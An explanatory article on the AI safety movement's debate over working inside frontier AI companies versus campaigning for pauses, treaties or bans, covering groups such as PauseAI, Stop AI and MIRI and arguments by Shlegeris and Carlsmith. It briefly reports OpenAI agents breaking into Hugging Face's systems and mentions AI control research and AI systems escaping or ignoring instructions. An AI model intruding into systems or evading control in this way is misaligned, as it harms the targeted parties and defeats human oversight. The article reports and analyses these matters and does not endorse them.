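# Working with AI companies or campaigning against them: the strategic debate in AI safety

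## What moderates and radicals in AI safety each do

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The term also refers to the loose movement of researchers, officials and campaigners who work on the problem, many of whom fear a catastrophe as large as human extinction. The systems that worry them come from the few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier AI companies. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. To change how AI develops, people have to change what these companies do, either by dealing with them directly or by getting someone else, usually a government, to force them.

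Moderates work at AI companies, advise them or test their models, and press for safety measures that the companies can afford. Radicals march, lobby and advertise for a pause, a ban or a treaty, and a few hold sit-ins at office entrances.

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops safety techniques for AI companies to use, called the two camps radicals and moderates. Radicals, in his sense, advocate costly restrictions on AI development. Moderates look for relatively cheap measures that a company could adopt on a small safety budget, and try to get that budget raised a little. He warned that his categories were "probably kind of dumb/misleading", and they do need to be applied with some care.

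The labels "moderate" and "radical" describe a person's strategy, not how large they think the risk is. Shlegeris calls himself a moderate but also describes the companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". A commenter on his post distinguished people with moderate beliefs from people who hold alarming beliefs but still choose moderate strategies. Shlegeris also admits that he mostly treats being a moderate as working with company staff, although a moderate could just as well lobby a government for a very small regulation.

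### How much a group demands and how it presses

The word "radical" also mixes two scales, the size of the demand and how disruptive the tactic is. The size of a demand is roughly how much a company would have to give up to comply. Adding a monitoring tool takes some engineers' time, while ending the training of new models could put the company out of business. The least disruptive tactic is engagement, which means advising, testing, negotiating with or working for a company to change what it does. Public campaigning is lawful pressure from outside, such as marches, petitions, lobbying, lawsuits and media work. Direct action, such as a blockade or an occupation, aims to disrupt and often breaks the law, but it is a separate category from violence.

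PauseAI, a network of local groups, makes a very large demand and uses lawful tactics. PauseAI (2024) proposes halting the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group wants individual countries to start immediately but thinks the pause must become global, because no country or company will give up its competitive position alone for long. Taken literally today, the proposal would stop the training of every new frontier model.

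PauseAI's methods are much tamer. Marchers agree to a code of conduct that bans physical and verbal aggression and requires respect for the police. The group describes its initiatives as lawful and peaceful in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, and its guidance on culture urges members to be "extra careful to not look crazy". Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports PauseAI's account that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter left and founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal action.

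Stop AI is radical on both scales. At a protest in February 2025, its members demanded that OpenAI close and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. Police arrested three of them for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

Pull the Plug, a British group, uses more disruptive tactics than PauseAI, but its demand is less definite and probably smaller. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* explains. An assembly might vote for a ban or for something quite mild, so the size of this demand is hard to state in advance. In the autumn of 2026, its members burst into a London hotel where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to address an industry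 dinner, and unfurled a banner, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

Campaigners' demands also change. Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began 2026 by asking only that the head of each major AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) took this from the group's website. A company could easily sign such a promise but would find it very hard to keep, and would have to act on it only if all its rivals signed too. By November the group's marchers wanted the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, as La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reported.

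The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a treaty too. In May 2026 it published a draft modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, with commentary and precedents for each article. MIRI campaigns through publishing and advertising. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) discussed a MIRI video planned for cinemas, with outdoor advertising in New York. ControlAI's methods are more conventional still. It lobbies legislators and holds no demonstrations, although it once flew a blimp over an international AI summit.

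| Who | What they ask for | How they press |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at AI companies | Small: better safeguards within the company's plans | Engagement, from inside |
| Redwood Research | Small: cheap countermeasures | Engagement, from outside |
| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Small: independent testing and investigation | Engagement, from outside |
| ControlAI | Large: a change in the course of AI development | Lobbying and advertising |
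| MIRI | Large: an international treaty | Books, advertising, speeches |
| PauseAI | Large: a global pause | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| PauseAI US | Large: a pause | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| Stop the AI Race | A conditional promise at first, then a treaty | Marches |
| Pull the Plug | Hard to size: binding citizens' assemblies | Marches and direct action |
| Stop AI | Very large: a permanent ban on AGI | Direct action, including blockades |

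The table simplifies a good deal. Company staff hold a wide range of views about pauses, and some have resigned over them. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, shares PauseAI's aim but has its own leadership. Hunger strikes are hard to classify because they don't obstruct anyone and need not break any law, yet few people would call them moderate. Trazzi and Reichstadter both took part in hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices in September 2025.

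On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, outside campaigners held a rally and then a sit-in at the same address, which a passer-by could easily have taken for a single protest. Former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were among those who rallied against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. At noon Stop AI's members took over and sat down in front of the entrance, and police arrested four, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

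People who use violence need to be distinguished more firmly from both moderates and radicals. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, the extremism researcher Mauro Lubrano told Fortune (2026) that it was easy to conflate groups seeking regulation or a pause with those who would destroy technology by force. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that the suspect had posted in PauseAI's public chat forum and that PauseAI condemned the attack.

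### From research offices to the street

Until 2022, few people campaigned publicly on catastrophic AI risk. Those who worried about it mostly did research, funded research, or built relationships with the companies and sometimes joined them. Many thought they had time. In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, Yudkowsky recalled with some scorn a 2021 forecast, influential among moderates, that put AGI at around 2050. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter inspired Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, to found PauseAI. The first protests on PauseAI's own list took place that May, at Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco and Microsoft in Brussels, all within five days. Engagement with the companies continued, and in the same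 month Altman backed a statement on AI risk issued by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

By 2026 protests had become larger and much more varied, though the range of people and places had widened more clearly than crowds had grown. A London march in February drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, and the marchers included picture-book illustrators and people angry about data centres' use of water. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. In October a campaign called Irreplaceable announced a walkout to "freeze AI", and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. Crowd sizes fluctuated in San Francisco, where Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in March by Trazzi's count and about 400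 in July, then only dozens in September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). About 150 came in November, while some twenty other cities held rallies on the same day. Within about a week of those rallies, hundreds marched in London with PauseAI's British branch, as Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported.

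### Access, credibility and public impact

Whether any of this works depends on the goal. One goal is access, which means that a company lets outsiders see its models and documents, talk to its staff, or discuss decisions that are still open. One sign of access is that an outside group publishes facts about a company's systems that the company had not announced. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, cite its August report as evidence that things were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

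A group has credibility when its audience believes it is competent and honest, and different audiences judge this differently. Shlegeris argues that company staff know enough to notice when he is bluffing. Members of parliament mostly cannot check the technical claims, so they have to judge the people making them. One sign that a group has credibility with politicians is that they sign its statements, as British MPs and Lords did with ControlAI's statement on extinction risk.

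Public impact covers what people outside the field know, want and do about AI, and what governments do as a result. One suitable measure is the change in the share of survey respondents who favour a pause from before a campaign to after it. The level of support alone is weak evidence of a campaign's effect. PauseAI cites American support of 64% to 69% for a pause, but people who already distrusted the companies might give that answer without having heard of PauseAI.

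A group can gain public attention at the expense of access to AI companies, or the reverse. A blockade may get protesters on the evening news but end their chances of meeting with company leaders. A researcher who signs a confidential testing agreement may get excellent access but be unable to tell the public what they find.

### How each approach can affect the other

The two approaches may help each other. A company that fears a ban may become more willing to grant moderates a request that is easy to meet. Moderates can also help radicals. MIRI, which wants development stopped, drew on an investigation by METR, which works with the companies.

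They may also harm each other. An ugly protest can discredit everyone who talks about extinction, including moderates who are negotiating. Moderates can hurt radicals by making a company look respectable, particularly if they are co-opted, meaning that they gain a role or access and come to serve the institution they meant to change. Stop AI's members seem to think this has already happened. In February 2025 one of them climbed on stage at a conference for effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer.

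A third possibility is that the approaches have little effect on each other because they reach different audiences. Redwood debates countermeasures with specialists, while PauseAI's volunteers hand out leaflets at Brixton tube station in London to commuters, few of whom will have heard of Redwood.

Moderates and radicals may instead compete for people and money. Joseph Miller suspended his doctorate in AI safety at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch. The marchers of September 2026 called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, and any safety researchers who did so would leave fewer inside the companies. It is less clear that the two groups compete for the same money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of established AI safety work, whereas Pull the Plug relies on an anonymous donor from the AI industry who might never have paid for technical research.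 Shlegeris attributes some of the difference between moderates and radicals to specialisation and says that many radical projects excite him.

More than one of these relations can hold at once. For example, a protest group might hold a march that helps a testing group get a hearing, and also hire away the testing group's best researcher.

Sociologists have closely studied the influence of radicals on moderates, which they call the radical flank effect. The term goes back to the sociologist Herbert Haines in 1984, according to The Conversation. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines includes both benefit and damage to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support or leverage, and negative if they lose it.

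Grandy and Hiatt describe how radicals can help or hurt moderates. The organisation under pressure may find the moderates reasonable by comparison, or it may lump the groups together and see the moderates as just as extreme. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) add that radicals can also increase the moderates' leverage. An executive who finds the moderates no more reasonable than before may still settle with them because the alternative has got worse.

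Suppose outside testers ask a company for two more weeks with a model before its release, and the company refuses. Protesters then gather outside the company to demand a ban. The testers will get their two weeks if the executives decide that they are the sensible people and that a deal with them would look good to legislators. But if the executives see everyone who talks about extinction as part of the same mob, the testers may lose the access they already had.

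Open quarrels between allies may help a movement, because much depends on whether the executives can tell the groups apart. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), a study of the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, found that conflict within a movement can benefit it by contributing to a radical flank effect. PauseAI US may benefit in a similar way when it announces that it does not work with Stop AI.

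Which groups count as the radical flank depends on who is judging. Haines notes that relevant outside audiences generally decide this, based on how legitimate they find a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. Redwood sees PauseAI as the radical flank, while PauseAI sees itself as a moderate group with a reputation to lose and considers Stop AI or Pull the Plug the flank. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, expects the flank to have a negative effect. He calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicts "an immune response" from the wider society. A company executive who does not distinguish between these groups may consider Fournes an extremist too.

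## The case for working with AI companies, and the replies

Moderates give several reasons for working with AI companies. The simplest is that a company may accept a safety measure that requires almost nothing of it, even if it cares little about catastrophe. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined a company that professes concern about AI risk but has only ten employees who really worry about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thought those ten could still do a lot of good.

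### Cheap measures at a careless company

Shlegeris is pessimistic about how much safety companies will pay for. A cautious developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, but he doubts that developers under competitive pressure will hold themselves to that. His argument for the ten runs roughly as follows:

- At least one company with very powerful AI will probably be careless about misalignment, and it may be the leader.
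- A careless company won't slow down for safety, but like many start-ups it lets staff pursue projects that nobody else minds.
- Some measures that substantially reduce the risk need little computing power and little cooperation from other teams.
- So a few capable people inside could make the company much less dangerous, and every major developer should have some.

The ten have little political capital. They keep their jobs because letting them work is less trouble than firing them, and colleagues will undo anything that makes their own jobs harder. This is part of why Redwood studies AI control, a set of techniques for stopping AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. Many of these techniques let one team handle most of the complexity itself. Outside researchers can help by preparing techniques that take little effort to adopt.

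Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* mostly disputed the idea that useful measures can avoid making other teams' work harder. One commenter, Rohin, drawing on his experience at Google, put the number of such measures at "approximately zero". Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. He soon allowed one exception, monitoring the company's internal use of its AI after the fact, which he thought would slow some people down, but probably not by much.

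Rohin also disputed how much computing power the ten people would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's total. Ten people among about a thousand researchers are 1% of the headcount, and Rohin expected their share of computing power to be even lower, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other teams' work. But he thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety research, so this disagreement doesn't matter much.

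The choice of people matters more. Rohin doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, and a defender of the scenario agreed that some of them would need unusual hustle and political skill. Other commenters feared that the company would see worried employees as troublemakers and stop hiring people like them, forbid them to publish evidence of danger, or confine its most advanced work to a small trusted group. This is a problem for the argument, which is about careless companies, because they seem more likely than most to do these things.

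Influence also requires that the company would not have adopted the measure anyway. When a commenter later asked Shlegeris for an example of success, he named the companies' research on AI control and their plans to use it, including Google DeepMind's safety plan. Someone replied that the idea of control is so obvious that the companies would probably have arrived at it without him. But companies in a race may skip even obvious precautions. Shlegeris maintained that Redwood's work had made a big difference to their plans, though he was judging his own influence.

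The argument for working at an AI company is much stronger at some companies than at others. One participant in the debate, who has talked to many people after they left AI companies, usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff. This person makes an exception for Anthropic, because many other employees there would put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more adds less.

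### Whether an expert audience improves judgement

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025), Shlegeris argued that moderates face more pressure than radicals to get things right, because their audience of company staff can catch their bluffs.

Specific requests give Shlegeris more feedback. If he asks a company to adopt a safeguard, he can see whether it does, and he can look for better arguments if it doesn't. A radical may not find out for a long time that a politician who seemed sympathetic never meant to help, although Shlegeris admits that moderates have also had trouble with insincere allies. He also feels free to add caveats and expects to learn from the people he is trying to persuade.

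He conceded that moderates can grow too friendly to the companies, that good habits of thought do not prove their strategy is right, and that working inside a company, which he does not do, carries substantial further risks to judgement. He also said that he spent about 20 minutes writing the post, plus 30 editing it and answering comments, and that he should probably have spent longer. His evidence is mostly his own experience and his impression of campaigners, many of whom strike him as sloppy thinkers who repeat slogans.

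A PauseAI volunteer who used to work in machine learning said this description did not match their experience. One recent campaign was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and the campaigners had considered how its staff would feel. But the volunteer had also struggled to have a real two-way conversation with people at the companies, and Shlegeris thinks radicals lack that kind of feedback.

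In the harshest reply, Yudkowsky charged that moderate circles select for beliefs that sound moderate because their members want to stay comfortable with one another, and that the truth about AI need not sound moderate. He cited two reports from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one forecasting AGI around 2050 and one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimating a 5% risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

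Other commenters corrected Yudkowsky. Carlsmith's estimate was about whether there would be strong incentives to build a much narrower class of system, one that plans, understands how to gain power over people and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power. The forecast also dated from 2020, not 2021. Yudkowsky accepted the corrections "as to these simple facts".

His general charge still holds after the corrections, but two reports are weak evidence for it. The forecast was also less certain than he made it sound. According to one commenter, it gave about a 25% chance of AGI by 2040. Shlegeris added that people were not yet pressing companies for concrete safety changes in 2020, so his argument about moderates did not apply to that period.

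Commenters then disagreed about whether the forecast's errors had been obvious. One compared them to a flaw in a published proof that anyone could have found by looking but nobody notices until a counterexample turns up. Another replied that calling an error obvious afterwards adds no evidence, and that people should get credit only for what they predicted in advance. Yudkowsky deserves some credit by that standard, because in 2021 he wrote, reluctantly, that his median date seemed to fall well before 2050.

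A simpler answer to Shlegeris is that moderate beliefs are different from moderate strategies. The commenter who made this distinction holds many political views outside the mainstream but votes for whichever party seems less bad at the time. Another commenter pointed out that a person could donate to PauseAI and still care whether well-informed defenders of Anthropic found that person's arguments reasonable. If so, radicals can get some of the benefit Shlegeris describes by choosing carefully whom they listen to.

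Friendship with company staff is a more difficult problem. The better you know and like people, the harder it is to see them as doing harm. The commenter who raised this thought it was the most basic cause of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Someone replied that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who are not generally doing anything bad, and the commenter agreed that this was fair. But the reply does not fully remove the worry, because those researchers work alongside the people who make the models more powerful and may pass on a more favorable view of that work.

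Feedback from company staff can also mislead. One commenter observed that the moderate learns about reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies". He learns from their objections which assumptions he can leave undefended and which constraints he must treat as fixed. He may pick up their blind spots along with their knowledge.

An expert audience may be the wrong audience. Critics compared moderates to the man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. One noted that almost all the advantages on Shlegeris's list apply even more strongly to working as a physicist, which nobody would recommend as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. It is easier to work out how to get a company to adopt a cheap safeguard than how to change how the world governs AI, and moderates may get good feedback only because they chose the easier question. A defender of Shlegeris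 denied that the questions differed much, then retracted about half of that claim. He still thought that both camps need to know why AI is dangerous and how fast it will advance, and that an expert audience should help with those questions.

But experts can be too demanding. Another commenter described a common exchange in which someone argues that superintelligence could cause extinction and a specialist finds a detail that may be wrong. The speaker thinks the detail doesn't affect the conclusion and can't spend ten years getting every detail right. The specialist decides that the speaker is ignorant and goes back to narrower questions. This is a stronger objection to Shlegeris's case than the complaint about friendship, because the scrutiny he values causes the exchange to fail.

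Shlegeris agreed that radicals can speak more freely in public about the companies. He voices some of his harsher opinions privately, sometimes to quite large groups. One commenter thought this was a disadvantage, because people who disagree with those opinions never get the chance to rebut them.

### Taking a job at a frontier AI company

In November 2025 Carlsmith, whose report Yudkowsky had attacked, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He went to help write the constitution of Claude, the company's AI model, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained the decision at length. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In a wiser world, he wrote, nobody would allow Anthropic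 or its rivals to try. He took the job anyway, for reasons that come down to this:

- Frontier AI companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing what they find.
- Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
- Someone with the right skills can improve how it does them, and will learn how AI development really works.
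- So working there may be the best way for that person to help.

He adds that the job could be right even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, provided that his own work does good. But the work might not help much, because most of the danger from misalignment probably comes from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and a better constitution won't help if the model disregards it. Carlsmith partly agrees, but answers that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, and that the constitution may affect other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

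A more general objection is that safety-minded employees help the company build dangerous AI faster. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) argued that recruiting for the companies gives them top engineers who help scale up their technology. Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing. But he judges Anthropic good on balance, because he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without it. He admits this comparison is tricky, since without the company Anthropic's staff would all be doing something else.

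People who want to restrain AI development may also do better outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith replied that a company can promote restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing so when it would cripple its business. This is a large exception, because stopping development unilaterally could easily do that.

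Greg Colbourn, a commenter, thought Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for refusing the job. He complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, opposing the company by lobbying for an international treaty. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and answers differently. Carlsmith said he might do more valuable work elsewhere but chose not to explain his thinking, so readers can't check the most important comparison, between this job and his other options.

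Safety staff may also lend a company legitimacy. The 2024 post argued that companies use their safety research to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers. It criticised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for advertising such jobs. In the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, 80,000 Hours replied that it lists only roles consistent with its published advice and had also published experts' views on the downsides of working on AI capabilities. Carlsmith tried to address the problem by spelling out how far his endorsement of Anthropic goes. That helps people who read his very long essay, but many more will learn only that someone known for worrying about AI now works there.

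Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could encourage groupthink and make others reluctant to criticise it. Carlsmith considers this a real drawback but is willing to add to it.

He took more care to protect his freedom to speak. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, although he keeps the communications staff informed. He returned to the case for restraint in March 2026, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The job has not stopped him from writing on that subject, but outsiders cannot tell how much he has chosen not to write.

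Pay caused the sharpest dispute. Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, a stake whose value rises and falls with the company's. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one critic argued that, as a basic precaution, people who help judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they find that it isn't. An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that he hardly ever thinks about its value when he argues for commercially costly measures. Another commenter answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know put far more pressure on his judgement than money did.

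Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now. He cited the money he could donate, his family, his security and his freedom to change careers, and acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. Another participant suggested that equity might make a safety advocate more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would know that he stood to lose money too. That seems plausible for colleagues, but the public has no particular reason to find him more persuasive because he holds equity.

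Defenders of such jobs can also point out that people are free to leave. Carlini writes in *Career update* that he joined Anthropic partly because he could leave after two months if everything were terrible, whereas founding a non-profit would have tied him down for two or three years. Carlsmith likewise says he will leave if he concludes the job was a mistake. But the freedom to leave protects people only if they can still recognise a mistake after some time in the job.

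### How co-optation works

Friendship, equity and lent legitimacy can combine into co-optation. Nobody has to offer a bribe or act in bad faith. It could go like this:

1. The company chooses which critics to hire or consult, and prefers those it finds reasonable.
2. The critic comes to depend on it for information, colleagues and perhaps income.
3. Daily contact teaches the critic which requests the company considers realistic, and the critic stops making the others.
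4. The critic keeps quiet in public to protect the relationship, which always seems worth more than any single complaint.
5. The company points to the critic as evidence that it takes safety seriously.
6. Outsiders who trust the critic relax, and the company has less reason to grant even small requests.

A company can assemble an agreeable group by choosing which critics to hire, without changing anyone's mind. So if a survey found that a company's safety staff were less worried than safety researchers elsewhere, that would not show that the job had changed their views.

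Co-optation and honest persuasion both leave a critic agreeing more with the company. To tell them apart, one would need to see how people with nothing at stake respond to the same evidence. Suppose a researcher joins a company, studies its test results and decides that some danger is smaller than she had feared. The company could show those results to comparable researchers who have no job, shares or friends there. If they change their minds too, the evidence probably persuaded her. If they don't, co-optation becomes more likely, particularly if her views keep moving in the company's favour on other questions.

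Companies keep much of this evidence confidential, so outsiders can often only compare what a person wrote before and after joining. Carlsmith has made this fairly easy by writing, when he joined Anthropic, that he worried more about misalignment than its typical employee and would plausibly have pushed harder for regulation. He also wrote that being unable to publish as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. If he drops one of these positions, readers can ask what evidence changed his mind.

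This check is harder to apply to the company as a whole. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and Michael Dickens, another commenter, asked him what conditions would justify it. A reader quoted an answer that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, speaking only for himself, had given to a similar question. Karnofsky would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he could not say in advance when to stop, because so much would depend on whether governments and rival companies took a pause seriously. He may well be right, but this leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to if it decides to carry on.

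## The case for public campaigning, and the replies

Campaigners want to make governments and rival companies take a pause in AI development seriously, and they doubt that anyone who works for an AI company will do this for them.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that AI safety was using only half of the available methods. She saw the field's habit of working within the system as a historical accident. Before ChatGPT, few outsiders would listen to warnings of an AI catastrophe, so there was little else the field could do, and working within the system suited people with technical tastes. Once the public would listen, campaigning became, in her view, a large opportunity that hardly anyone had taken.

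### Pressure that moderates can use

Elmore expected outside pressure on companies to help moderates. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, had to worry that companies would refuse to show it their models. With enough pressure, she suggested, companies might beg the centre to test their models so that the public and the government would leave them alone. She also expected voluntary pledges to become easier to win, since a company has little reason to sign one until its reputation needs help. She had seen this pattern in animal welfare, where she used to work.

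If she is right, a campaign for a pause may mostly produce things that moderates want. For a company trying to calm the public, inviting testers in is easier than pausing. Elmore would still welcome the testing, because she expected talk of a pause to make room for other safety rules. Someone who thinks that only a halt can prevent extinction has less reason to welcome it.

Pressure could also make companies less cooperative. One reader asked Elmore whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement if protests for a pause had started six months earlier. Nobody can know, but if the executives had refused, campaigners would have lost something too, because they cite company leaders' fears to show that their own are respectable. Elmore thought so many people now discussed AI risk that companies and officials would no longer blame all of them for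 what one group did.

Another reader said that a campaign can work from outside without being hostile, and gave Martin Luther King as an example. Elmore agreed that friendly methods should come first, but she would not rule out hostility short of violence because she thinks it sometimes works when nothing else does.

Elmore chose "pause" as the demand because it is hard to misunderstand, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. It also puts the burden of proof on the companies, which would have to show that their product is safe before building it. But if governments cap computing power while researchers keep improving their training methods, lifting the cap later could produce a sudden and dangerous jump in what AI can do. Elmore took this risk seriously and mentioned one remedy, raising the cap on a schedule, though that is much harder to convey in a slogan.

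### Naming extinction

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people who fear extinction from AI too often raise milder risks with politicians instead. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he described a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

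Soares believes that listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. He also thinks that a small request undermines a grave warning. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened and passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares asked why supporters who really expected everyone to die would propose annual reports. He suspected that politicians sensed the mismatch and saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry for the benefit of its biggest firms.

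A friend who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admitted that the veto didn't settle their disagreement, since each of them could interpret it to fit what they already believed.

He has somewhat better evidence from the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which argues bluntly that superintelligence would kill everyone. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would yet do so in public. So blunt claims can evidently win over some serious readers, but they had done less to get legislators to take the public risk that legislation requires.

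In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Shlegeris agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns. He objected to treating a contested belief as obvious, because listeners who doubt it may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He prefers to state his concerns plainly and say which ones he expects people to question. Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend or fake certainty. He meant courage in what people say, and a polite, modest speaker can still mention the risk of extinction.

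They disagreed more about strategy than about manners. A critic in the same discussion argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not think of any opponent it would have won over. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the wider conversation, though he allowed that this memory might be hindsight. A moderate wants the bill to pass, whereas Soares cares more about what legislators believe after the vote. His priority is reasonable only if there is time for another bill.

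People who speak candidly will also have different messages. One participant, arguing from the position of someone who puts the risk at around 25%, could not honestly say that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop". This participant thought a coalition demanding a stop would make things worse in many possible futures, much as Iranian leftists who confidently opposed the Shah did not get the revolution they wanted. If everyone followed Soares's advice, legislators would hear more alarm but also more disagreement about what to do.

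### How PauseAI expects volunteers to change policy

A legislator can believe a clear warning about AI and still do nothing. In mid-2026, Matilda da Rui and Fournes blamed this on incentives in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels that February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but go broke if they lose it alone. Politicians likewise avoid unusual positions, even when they privately hold them.

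Widespread concern does not solve this problem if nobody organises it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a finding that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while the country's AI bill has stalled. PauseAI's leaders hope to turn opinion into policy roughly as follows:

1. Volunteers recruit people they already know, because people join movements mostly through someone they trust.
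2. Organisers train further organisers, who start new local groups and national chapters.
3. Members keep writing to their representatives, and the more experienced ones visit them.
4. Legislators see that voters care and will remember the issue at the next election, so those who privately agree can afford to act.
5. As more governments adopt rules, holding out becomes costlier for the rest. Meanwhile, policy organisations prepare the details of a treaty.
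6. Some shocking event briefly makes drastic action possible, and a movement that already exists pushes governments to sign.

PauseAI's leaders think that, besides volunteers' work, a pause requires experts and other elites to agree on it and someone to have a technical plan ready. They leave both of these jobs mainly to others.

The letters are a weak point. Da Rui and Fournes expect representatives to judge mass messages by their number and the commitment they show, not by how well they are written. But PauseAI has a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. The easier a message is to send, the weaker the evidence that its sender will remember the issue on polling day. Visits and meetings should count for much more, and they take far more of a volunteer's time.

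A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, doubted that a constituency was necessary. The American government had recently banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public movement asking for it. The commenter suggested that perhaps a few people with contacts in the White House had more leverage than thousands of volunteers. Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without public pressure, but maintained that existing incentives do not favour a lasting international pause, and that one executive can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly. His argument seems right for a treaty, which has to survive several elections, but less convincing for emergency measures.

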